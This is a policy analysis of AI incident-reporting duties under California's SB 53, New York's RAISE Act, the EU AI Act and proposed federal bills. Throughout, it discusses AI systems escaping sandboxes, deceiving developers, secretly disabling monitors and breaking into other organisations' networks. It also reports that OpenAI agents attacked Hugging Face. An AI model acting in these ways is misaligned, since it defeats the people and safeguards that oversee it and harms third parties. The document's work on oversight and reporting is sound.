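SB 53 itself was wider in July 2025 than when Newsom signed it in September. The committee's analysis for the July hearing gives the earlier wording, which differs from the final text as follows:

| Kind of event | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights, including theft | Reportable without any harm | Only if death or bodily injury results |
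| Loss of control | If it causes death, bodily injury or financial or property damage | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable without any test of risk | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |

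The lower casualty threshold made the final law slightly broader, but the final law also requires the harm to come from a single incident. The July text had allowed it to come from a "scheme, or course of conduct", so a model's many linked frauds could have counted together.

In September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the changes narrowing the bill, including the new focus on actual harm, were meant to "address opposition concerns". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

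The July text deserved some of the criticism. It covered every unauthorised access to a model's weights, regardless of risk, so the contractor's forgotten account might have been reportable if he had used it even once. The legislature could have fixed this by borrowing the increased-risk test from SB 1047, and it did add a similar test to the deception category. For stolen weights and loss of control, it required an injury instead. That requirement excludes trivial cases, but also a hostile state's theft of a leading model if nobody is injured.

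Newsom's veto of SB 1047 doesn't explain the choice either. In his veto message, he objected to which models the bill covered and how strictly it regulated them, but he didn't single out the reporting duty.

In New York, the wider definition never took effect. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after the legislature had agreed to rewrite it. The changes went well beyond the "certain clarifications" she described in her signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* reproduces. The bill that followed on 6 January 2026 largely aligned the act with California's law, and the final version replaced "safety incident" with California's "critical safety incident". Hochul had complained of a lack of specificity. California's definition is more specific, but mostly because it leaves out events that cause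 no injury.

### A duty to report what is new

Arnold and Llerena object to conditions that a developer can verify only after an investigation, rather than simply proposing a return to the older texts. It may take weeks to establish whether a model deceived its developer or whether an event shows a greater risk to the public, and a report is meant to start that inquiry. They would keep deception and loss of control as sufficient but not necessary grounds for a report. At a minimum, they would make model theft and loss of control reportable even if they cause no harm.

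Beyond that, they would base the duty on "what information is most likely to update the government or public's understanding of risks". They suggest including events that:

- are unexpected
- indicate advanced capabilities in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity
- reveal a failure of safety or security

These tests would cover much that the four current categories miss. If a model designed a dangerous pathogen during a routine research task, the incident would qualify under the second test, even if the researcher deleted the design at once. A sandbox escape would qualify under the third, without anyone having to decide whether the model had been deceptive.

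The unexpectedness test is the weakest as it stands. A developer that had privately predicted a sandbox escape could claim to have expected it, so the most pessimistic companies would have the least to report. A rule could avoid this by basing the test on what the developer had already told the state or the public. An escape would then count as unexpected if the developer's published safety documents described the sandbox as secure, whatever its engineers privately believed.

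The capability test also needs a limit. Developers now routinely test new models for hacking skill, and each new model is likely to do better than the last. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously. A regulator would want to know that, but it is a test result, not an incident. If developers had to report every improved score, the agency would receive many reports and learn little from them. It would be better to cover steady progress in regular summaries, and incident reports could cover sudden jumps.

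Arnold and Llerena would address over-reporting by asking less of developers where the reporting duty is broader. A wide range of events could require only a brief notice, while the narrow categories in today's laws could trigger more onerous disclosures. This would spare developers more work than it would spare the agency, whose staff would still have to read every notice and recognise the important ones. Arnold and Llerena accept that governments would need more staff and expertise, and probably outside auditors. Other industries have tried broad reporting duties, and their experience is a better guide to the likely number of reports than anything in the AI laws so far.

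### Rules that can change, and questions after the first notice

Some events that are alarming in 2026 may be routine in 2028. Arnold and Llerena therefore want agencies to have a narrow power to refine what developers must report, so they can add new kinds of event and drop those that experts have come to understand. Agencies could also make the requirements less vague by publishing examples each year of what does and doesn't qualify, which a legislature would struggle to do by statute.

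They would also have developers report in two stages when an immediate full report would interfere with containing the incident. The company would first send a simple notice, then a thorough account once it has resolved the event or when officials ask for it. They think only the most serious incidents need a rapid response from the police or others. Current state laws have something close to the first stage, since the required statement is so short. These laws mostly lack the second stage, though New York's new office could add it by rule.

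For the second stage officials would need investigative powers, because they often won't know which details matter until after the event. Arnold and Llerena list questions that OpenAI's voluntary account of the Hugging Face breach left open. Several would apply to almost any escape:

- How difficult was the sandbox to escape, and had the developer secured it properly?
- Did the prompts or incentives in the task push the model towards this behaviour?
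- How did its safeguards differ from those on the public version?
- How long did the developer take to notice, and then to stop it?
- Had anything similar happened before?
- What will the developer change before it restarts the model?

The answers would let an official distinguish a capable model in a good sandbox from an ordinary model in a bad one, which isn't possible with only a date and a short statement.

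Detailed incident reports would also be worth stealing. The present four-item form can omit technical instructions, but a full account of how a model defeated its controls very likely couldn't. Arnold and Llerena call for clear confidentiality rules, but they also want states to share more information with the federal government and allies such as the United Kingdom, and in some cases with the public or companies that use the same vulnerable software. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. A two-stage system allows some compromise, because the wide first notice can omit technical detail and officials could read the most sensitive records on the company's premises without taking copies.

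Arnold and Llerena think all of this applies especially to unreleased models. The current duty to report incidents already covers these models, but other parts of the laws depend on a release. For example, developers in California publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the first and most sophisticated users of their own systems, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. If developers also use those systems to speed up their own research, the gap between what the company knows and what the public can see may grow. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports on these models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has argued that a regular schedule saves time and removes the temptation to rush an assessment before a launch.

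### The incentive not to look

A duty to report problems gives a company a reason not to look for them. This is a serious difficulty for a duty that covers near misses, which often leave no trace outside the developer's own logs. An injured technician will go to hospital whether or not the company reviews its records, but a model that briefly evaded its monitor may never be noticed if nobody checks.

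Suppose two developers each have 20 sandbox escapes in a year. The first reviews all its logs, finds all 20 and reports them. The second reviews a twentieth of its logs, then finds and reports one. To a legislator reading the reports, the careless developer looks twenty times safer. The standard of reasonable belief doesn't solve this, because it depends on facts the developer has learned, not those it could have learned with more effort.

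Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, companies have a reason to skip it or do it badly. SB 53 already creates this incentive in its quarterly summaries, since a large frontier developer that assesses less has less to disclose. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for assessments and would let companies submit anonymised and combined reports so that nobody suffers for uncovering a problem.

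Minimum requirements are a better remedy than anonymity. Anonymity protects a diligent company's reputation, but it makes follow-up questions harder and may not last with so few frontier developers. The exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception also helps, because a safety team can search for that behaviour without creating a reportable incident. A wider reporting duty should keep a similar exclusion, but one narrow enough that a developer must still report a model that breaks into a real company's network during a test.

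Developers have their own reasons to monitor for some incidents, such as theft of their weights or agents damaging customers' files. They have less reason to look for odd behaviour in an internal test that affects no customer, so a legal duty to monitor would make the most difference there.

### OpenAI's request to widen SB 53

OpenAI asked California on 21 August 2026 to add a monitoring duty to SB 53, the state's AI safety law, a month after disclosing that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to SB 53. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI's global affairs team asked that the law require "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential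 serious incidents", which it defines as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The company also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

The word "could" would cover events that have not yet caused damage, and the monitoring duty would make it harder for a developer to avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. But the request is much narrower than Arnold and Llerena's proposals. It covers only intrusions into other organisations' systems, so it would exclude the theft of OpenAI's own weights and a model's unexpected skill with pathogens. It might also exclude an agent that wiped a hospital's server without exposing confidential data. The quoted passage includes a duty to monitor but no explicit duty to report the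 findings, so lawmakers would still have to connect the new duty to the definition of a critical safety incident.

OpenAI has changed its position considerably. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that the bill would chill the AI economy, and it didn't support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. The Next Web reports that it has since backed the New York and Illinois laws. Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings with SB 53, found its account of having supported the law "a little funny". He still welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is new to many policymakers.

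Some observers suspect that OpenAI wants rules its rivals can't afford to follow. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specialises in systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra staff, technology and internal reviews could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules in a letter to Newsom a year earlier: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary, and saw no contradiction between that view and his concern about a moat.

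The suspicion that an amendment would shield large developers from competition is reasonable, but its force depends on whom the amendment would cover. SB 53's computing threshold already excludes most start-ups, and the legislature could confine monitoring to large frontier developers. Any company covered would still face substantial costs. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The core of Arnold and Llerena's plan is a wider reporting duty without compulsory monitoring, which would cost far less, so the concern about competition has little force against it.

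OpenAI made its request in the final days of California's legislative session, and The Next Web, citing Politico, reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. Neither Newsom's office nor Wiener's spokesperson answered Politico's questions. Amending California's law would not change the law in New York or Illinois, which wrote the definition into their own statutes. Until those states made the same change, a developer would have to judge the same event by two different definitions.

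## The European Union's duty to report serious incidents

A developer that offers its models in Europe must already report "serious incidents" under the European Union's AI Act. The term covers many more kinds of harm than "critical safety incident" does in the American state laws. A single death or discrimination by a hiring tool can qualify. But the harm must usually have happened already, so the European duty leaves out most near misses too.

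### One duty for models, another for high-risk systems

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act covers companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the safety rules for these models assumed the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the rules in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

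These companies must track serious incidents, document them and report them "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities. Fines under the act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

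Article 73 covers companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants or scoring borrowers. They report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred, and that authority must take appropriate measures within seven days. If a software firm builds a recruitment tool on another company's model and the tool systematically rejects women, the firm would report to a national authority under Article 73, and the model's developer might also have to report to the AI Office under Article 55. The law firm Latham & Watkins advises businesses with both duties to align their reporting processes where they can.

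Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The Omnibus, an amending law of 2026, then postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, gives 2 December 2027 as the date for a related duty, which requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, reporting under it should in practice begin when the other high-risk rules do. The duty on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

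### Four outcomes that make an incident serious

The definition is in Article 3(49), which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* quotes. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
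- "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights"
- serious harm to property or the environment

Several of the hypothetical cases that the state laws miss or leave in doubt would clearly count in Europe. If a terrorist used a model's help to make a nerve agent and killed four people, the incident would count whether or not a "catastrophic risk" had materialised, because a single death is enough. If an escaped model destroyed $900 million worth of equipment, that would be serious harm to property even if nobody was hurt. The technician's broken wrist would probably count too, since the Commission's draft treats a temporary impairment of a body function as serious harm to health. The company wouldn't have to establish that anyone had lost control of the model.

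But if the technician pulled her hand away in time, there would be nothing to report. The European definition also has no equivalent of the American category for a model that deceives its developer. If a model secretly disabled its monitoring software, its developer would have no serious incident to report in Europe until one of the four outcomes followed.

The AI Act's reporting duty also covers breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, a category the American laws lack. Read literally, it would cover every case of unlawful discrimination in which an AI system played a part, because the AI Act doesn't require the breach to be serious. The Commission's draft would limit reporting to breaches that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". The Charter is the EU's list of fundamental rights. The draft's examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates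 because of their ethnicity or gender, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of some ethnic backgrounds.

The infrastructure outcome is narrow too, because the disruption must be irreversible. The draft's examples are damage that requires physical rebuilding, contaminated water, and the permanent loss of essential records such as patient data. A two-day blackout caused by a model might not qualify if engineers restored everything afterwards, though a death during the blackout would still count on its own.

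### Deadlines and contents under the Code of Practice

Article 55 doesn't set a deadline in days or list what a report must contain. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the AI Office published in July 2025, specifies both. Companies that sign the code agree, under Commitment 9 of its safety and security chapter, to send a first report within a period that depends on the harm. The table compares these periods with Article 73's deadlines for high-risk systems.

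| Outcome | Code of Practice, for general-purpose models | Article 73, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 if the breach is widespread across several EU countries |

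Under the Code, the deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" a causal link between the model and the harm, a standard close to New York's reasonable belief. The deadlines allow for "exceptional circumstances", which the Code doesn't define.

The first report must give, as far as the company knows:

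- when the incident began and ended
- the harm, and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- which model was involved, and what material shows its involvement
- what the company has done or will do in response
- what it recommends that the authorities do

If some of this is still unknown, the company records the gap and files anyway. While the incident remains unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution. An incident is resolved when the company has taken steps to repair the harm where possible and to assess and reduce the related risks. The final report adds a root cause analysis, including the inputs, the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. It must also describe any relevant patterns from the company's monitoring, which may include data on near misses. The company keeps its records for at least five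 years.

The Code thus already has the second stage that Arnold and Llerena want for American reports, and it requires far more information than California's four-item form. Its reports would also answer several of the questions they would ask a developer after a sandbox escape. But the Code collects information about near misses only in reports on serious incidents, so a developer with 20 near misses and no serious incident has nothing to file.

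The five-day category is the main exception. A company that had signed the Code would have to report the theft of a model's weights within five days of learning of it, even if nobody had been injured. But a cybersecurity breach isn't one of the four outcomes in Article 3(49), and the Code's glossary gives the act's definitions priority over its own wording. A company could therefore argue that a theft with no further consequences isn't a serious incident. The AI Office could answer that the theft is itself serious harm to property. The act doesn't settle the point, and the law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

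### What signing the Code does, and the Commission's template

The duty in Article 55 applies whether or not a company signs the voluntary Code. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the act. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the advantages as less administrative work and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign may prove its compliance by other appropriate methods, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. It would then have to persuade the AI Office that its own timetable met the requirement to report "without undue delay".

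OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If either reported a serious hack on the ninth day, it would have missed the five-day deadline. Any fine would presumably still depend on the act, so the AI Office would have to show that nine days was an undue delay. The company would find that hard to deny, because it had accepted in advance that five days was reasonable.

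On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* says that the form's fields follow the Code's requirements and that companies can use it to show they comply with Article 55(1)(c). The Commission wanted reporting to be consistent and transparent, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). The law firm act legal suggests in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the form should have a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

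The Commission also states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a recital of the Code says the same. Without this assurance, a company's lawyers might advise it to deny for as long as possible that an incident was serious. act legal compares this assurance with European data-protection law, under which notifying the authorities of a breach doesn't automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. The assurance prevents the AI Office from treating the report itself as a confession, but it gives no immunity for what the report reveals. If the root-cause analysis showed that the company had switched off a safeguard it had promised to use, the AI Office could still pursue that.

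### Harm that an AI system causes indirectly

The words "directly or indirectly" widen the definition considerably, and the Commission tried to explain them in its draft guidance on Article 73. It published the draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) describes the consultation as a step before a final version. The draft marks several passages as incomplete, and its interpretations are not binding.

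Under the draft, a malfunction causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. In one example, an AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly, a doctor relies on the analysis and makes the wrong diagnosis, and the resulting treatment injures the patient. The system's error led indirectly to the injury, even though a person made the final decision.

The draft excludes harm that results from users' unexpected errors. The system must have been used for its intended purpose or misused in a reasonably foreseeable way. If the doctor had used software for chest scans to examine a knee, the provider could argue that it had no duty to report.

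The example is awkward because software that reads medical images is often a regulated medical device. For these devices, the act limits reports under Article 73 to breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and the injury would be reported to the authorities under the medical-device rules. In another of the draft's examples, a credit-scoring system wrongly marks one person as unreliable, so a bank refuses them a loan. This is clearly indirect causation, but it is hard to see which of the four outcomes it meets. The draft requires interference with rights "on a large scale", and one mistaken refusal falls well short of that.

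General-purpose models make the problem worse because they have no single intended purpose. Suppose a driver follows a chatbot's directions and dies in a crash on the way. He would otherwise have taken another road, so on a literal reading the model indirectly led to his death, though nobody would want that reported. The draft doesn't cover incidents under Article 55 and refers providers of general-purpose models to the Code and to separate Commission guidelines. The Code also uses "directly or indirectly", but without the draft's limits on unexpected use.

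### The case for the wider definition

The Commission wants incident reports to work as an early warning system, and discrimination shows why a wider definition of "serious incident" helps. A woman rejected by a recruitment tool usually doesn't know why, or even that software made the choice. The provider can compare thousands of decisions and see that the tool rejects women more often, so its report gives the authority information it would otherwise be unlikely to get. Such reports are useful even if emergency services can't do much with them, because the EU sends them to authorities that supervise products, which must pass them on to the bodies that protect fundamental rights.

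The wider definition is also easier for companies to apply, because an engineer can usually tell whether somebody died. It doesn't require the hardest judgment in the American laws, which is whether a deception has made a catastrophe more likely.

The duty's breadth makes it less clear which minor incidents companies must report. Under the draft, damage to property is serious if it exceeds 5% of the purchase price and the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. By that test, an agent that ruined a single laptop might have caused a serious incident. According to a footnote, companies should also consider the scale and monetary value of the harm, which probably excludes the laptop but leaves the boundary unclear. The Commission itself acknowledged the danger of overload, justifying its narrow reading of fundamental rights by the need to keep out reports that require no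 action from the authorities.

A provider must also know about the harm before it can report it, and the developer of a general-purpose model is often several steps away from the harm. The Code therefore requires signatories to review police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to tell users and other businesses how to report problems to them. Companies must look beyond their own logs, but the Code doesn't specify how thoroughly.

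### Overlap with data-protection, cyber and financial rules

Many European companies already have to report incidents under other laws. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, requires operators of essential services to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting serious disruptions. Banks and other financial firms report under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), and any organisation that loses control of personal data may have to notify the authorities under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

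Article 73 reduces this duplication. According to the law firm Jones Walker, when equivalent reporting rules already cover certain high-risk systems, the AI Act requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. The Commission's draft gives the example of an AI system that decides which districts lose electricity during a shortage. If the system used a proxy for household income and repeatedly cut off poor areas, the provider would have to report the discrimination under the AI Act, even though other rules covered the power cuts. The law firm A&O Shearman presents these provisions as a way to limit "reporting fatigue". But makers of AI for machinery, lifts and toys may still have to report the same incident twice, and the Commission has promised to explain later how the AI Act interacts with the other rules.

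This relief applies to reports under Article 73, not to a developer's reports under Article 55. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test, breaks into an electricity company's network and copies its customers' personal data. The electricity company may have to send an early warning under NIS2 within 24 hours and a separate data-protection notice. The developer has five days under the Code to report to the AI Office. The company's and the developer's reports overlap only partly, because the company knows what was copied but may not know that an AI agent was responsible, while the developer has the agent's logs. A greater danger than duplication is that the authorities receive these reports separately and don't connect them.

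### Reports since August 2026

The Commission has confirmed that developers are filing reports, but little else about them is public. OpenAI reported its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. On 7 September 2026, ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* reported that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI but wouldn't say when it had arrived.

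The two outlets disagree about what OpenAI reported. ABC Color connects the report to a German wiki that thousands of agents had used as a noticeboard between May and July, while Euractiv writes that OpenAI never reported that incident. Both could be right about the facts if Regnier meant the report on Hugging Face, and his quoted words are consistent with that.

A Commission spokesperson also told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers had said that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May and looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used it for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the rest. Euractiv infers that the company may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly. The act's wording makes that reading easy, because an attempted attack that harms nothing is hard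 to fit into any of the four outcomes.

It is also disputed whether the act covers a model that is still in testing. Euronews raised the question in October in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and Punto Informatico reported that some legal experts say the act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official answered that the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that they take effect once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also considers the Hugging Face incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

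The Code is broader on this point because its signatories promise to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including during development. But the Code is voluntary and can't add to the legal duties in the act. If a court accepted the experts' view, a signatory that did not report an incident in testing would not have broken the law, although it would have broken its commitment under the Code.

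The Commission has incomplete information about incidents. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, some of them about safety, outside testing and the monitoring of released models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Companies can be fined for misleading answers to such requests. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had filed reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

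According to Uuk, the Commission also asked how the two companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. He summarises an open letter from three civil-society groups and several researchers and members of the European Parliament. The signatories point out that the act's strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

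## The case for one federal duty in place of state ones

From January 2027, AI developers in the United States will have to follow three state incident reporting laws, in California, New York and Illinois. Officials in those states may forward reports to the federal government but don't have to. Several members of Congress and Anthropic want a single federal duty instead. The members' bills would also stop states from enforcing their own duties, which is called preemption, and most of the dispute is about that.

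### One report to one recipient

The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the main House bills, says a uniform national standard would prevent a "patchwork of state regulations". Rep. Erin Houchin of Indiana, quoted in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, warned that "fifty different state laws" could make America fall behind China.

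So far only three states have such a law, and they share one definition of a critical safety incident. A developer that files in New York within 72 hours can send much the same document to Cal OES, well within California's 15-day deadline. Complying in three states therefore takes little extra work today. It would take more if the definitions diverged, for instance if California alone adopted the monitoring duty that OpenAI has requested.

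A stronger argument is that the federal government has more expertise. If a foreign intelligence service copies a developer's model weights, federal agencies may have classified information about the hackers and know whether they have attacked other laboratories. A state emergency office normally can't see that material. The federal government also already has some of the technical staff. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

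In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argues that any serious regulation of AI will fall to the federal government, because it has far more expertise and money than any state and because states can't run high-stakes national-security projects. Such expertise takes more than a few months to build, so he wants Congress to start before an emergency. Routine incident reports would help, because officials who had read two years of minor ones would have something to compare a serious one with.

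Bullock cites an episode from June 2026 as a warning. On 12 June the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from everyone. The government had apparently been caught by surprise, and it used powers that were not designed for AI. Only the federal government could have made that decision, so federal officials need the information. But an incident-reporting law might not have given them warning, because they were concerned about a vulnerability in the model and the state laws require reports only of events.

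These are good reasons to send reports to Washington, but they don't justify ending reports to California, since sending a second copy takes a developer almost no extra work. Only the complaint about divergent rules supports preemption, and the rules currently differ very little. A single recipient also makes the whole system depend on one department. Bullock himself observes that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns.

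### What the states answer

The states' simplest reply is that there is no federal law to defer to. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported in October 2026 that Congress had yet to pass a law on AI. An earlier attempt in Congress to remove state rules without replacing them had failed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) recounts that the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told MeriTalk that state lawmakers had been a "backstop for tech accountability" while Congress stalled.

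State law can also serve as a model for federal law, a pattern sometimes called reverse federalism. Bullock found that parts of the June 2026 House draft copied SB 53's transparency provisions almost word for word. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that when the company endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it preferred federal rules but considered the bill a solid starting point for them, since "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington".

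So far, the states have given Congress little to work from beyond the wording of their laws. California's duty is less than a year old, its first public summary isn't due until 1 January 2027, and the duties in New York and Illinois haven't begun. If Congress copied SB 53 now, it would adopt a definition before anyone outside Cal OES could say how many reports it produces.

Bullock objects to preemption more because of its effect on future state laws than on existing ones. He thought the June draft contained the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but still judged the draft "net-negative". State AI laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones, so blocking them could keep the rules of 2026 in place while the models improve. He would accept preemption of a state duty only if a strong federal duty on the same subject replaced it.

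### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump tried to restrain state AI laws without waiting for Congress. His order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", told several agencies, including the Department of Justice, to identify and challenge "onerous" state laws. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) explain in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the order also used funding as leverage, directing the Commerce Department to restrict certain broadband funds for states with such laws and other agencies to consider withholding grants. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said the administration would spare child-safety laws, but that promise doesn't cover incident-reporting laws.

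Opposition came from both parties. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said that "an executive order can't block states", and Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology said only Congress could preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast wrote in June 2026 that the effort had "stalled in the courts", although the legal challenge it named was a threat by Colorado's attorney general to sue.

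The order doesn't release a developer from SB 53, which took effect a few weeks later. Withholding broadband money pressures a legislature, but it doesn't suspend a company's duty to report. The Justice Department could ask a court to strike down a state's reporting duty, but it would probably need a constitutional argument, because no federal incident-reporting statute exists that the duty could conflict with.

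The White House also offered no substitute for the state laws at first. In its March 2026 policy framework, quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, it told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". Under that policy, preempting the state laws would have left nobody with a general duty to receive the reports.

### Three federal proposals

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. They later split it up and put the safety rules for the largest models into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. Anthropic has privately circulated its own draft, which Politico revealed on 16 October. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises the draft.

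| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident, with no need for actual harm; deception of the developer is left out | Unauthorised access to weights, or their theft or alteration; loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception showing materially increased catastrophic risk | Critical safety incident; definition not in press accounts |
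| Developer's deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from facts supporting a reasonable belief; 24 hours, to a law enforcement agency, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Not in press accounts |
| Recipient | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Department of Commerce |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Not in press accounts |
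| Effect on state law | Blocks laws "specifically regulating" model development, for three years | Blocks state duties on incident reporting, risk transparency and outside audits, with no end date | Overrides some state laws on the same three subjects |

The June draft protected state laws on what happens after a model's release, so a state might have kept its duty to report incidents involving released models but lost the one covering models still in testing, which outsiders know least about. Trahan's office evidently intended a more uniform result, since it told Saxena that the three state frontier laws would be "federalized" (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

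The definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is essentially the state definition without the injury requirements. A developer would have 72 hours to report stolen weights even if nobody was hurt. It would also have to report the case of the technician who pulled her hand away from the robotic arm in time, if blocking a stop command counts as a loss of control.

That proviso matters because the bill drops the injury requirement without defining "loss of control". A strict reader could apply the phrase to any agent that runs for a minute after someone tells it to stop. The bill lets the Under Secretary ask for more information in each report but does not expressly let her decide what counts as an incident. The developer would also have to report the contractor with the forgotten account if he used it even once to open the weights.

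The bill has tougher penalties than SB 53. It covers every frontier developer, including small ones, and counts each day of a continuing violation separately, so a report ten days late could cost $10 million. It is less clear how the bill compares with the New York and Illinois laws, which allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the same daily penalty in the June draft might be weaker than theirs, because those laws don't clearly limit a continuing violation to $1 million a day.

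A federal report could also have larger consequences than a state one. After an incident, the Under Secretary could order a new outside assessment of a very large developer, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The state reporting sections give Cal OES no comparable powers. These federal powers would make a report more useful but also give a developer more to lose by filing one.

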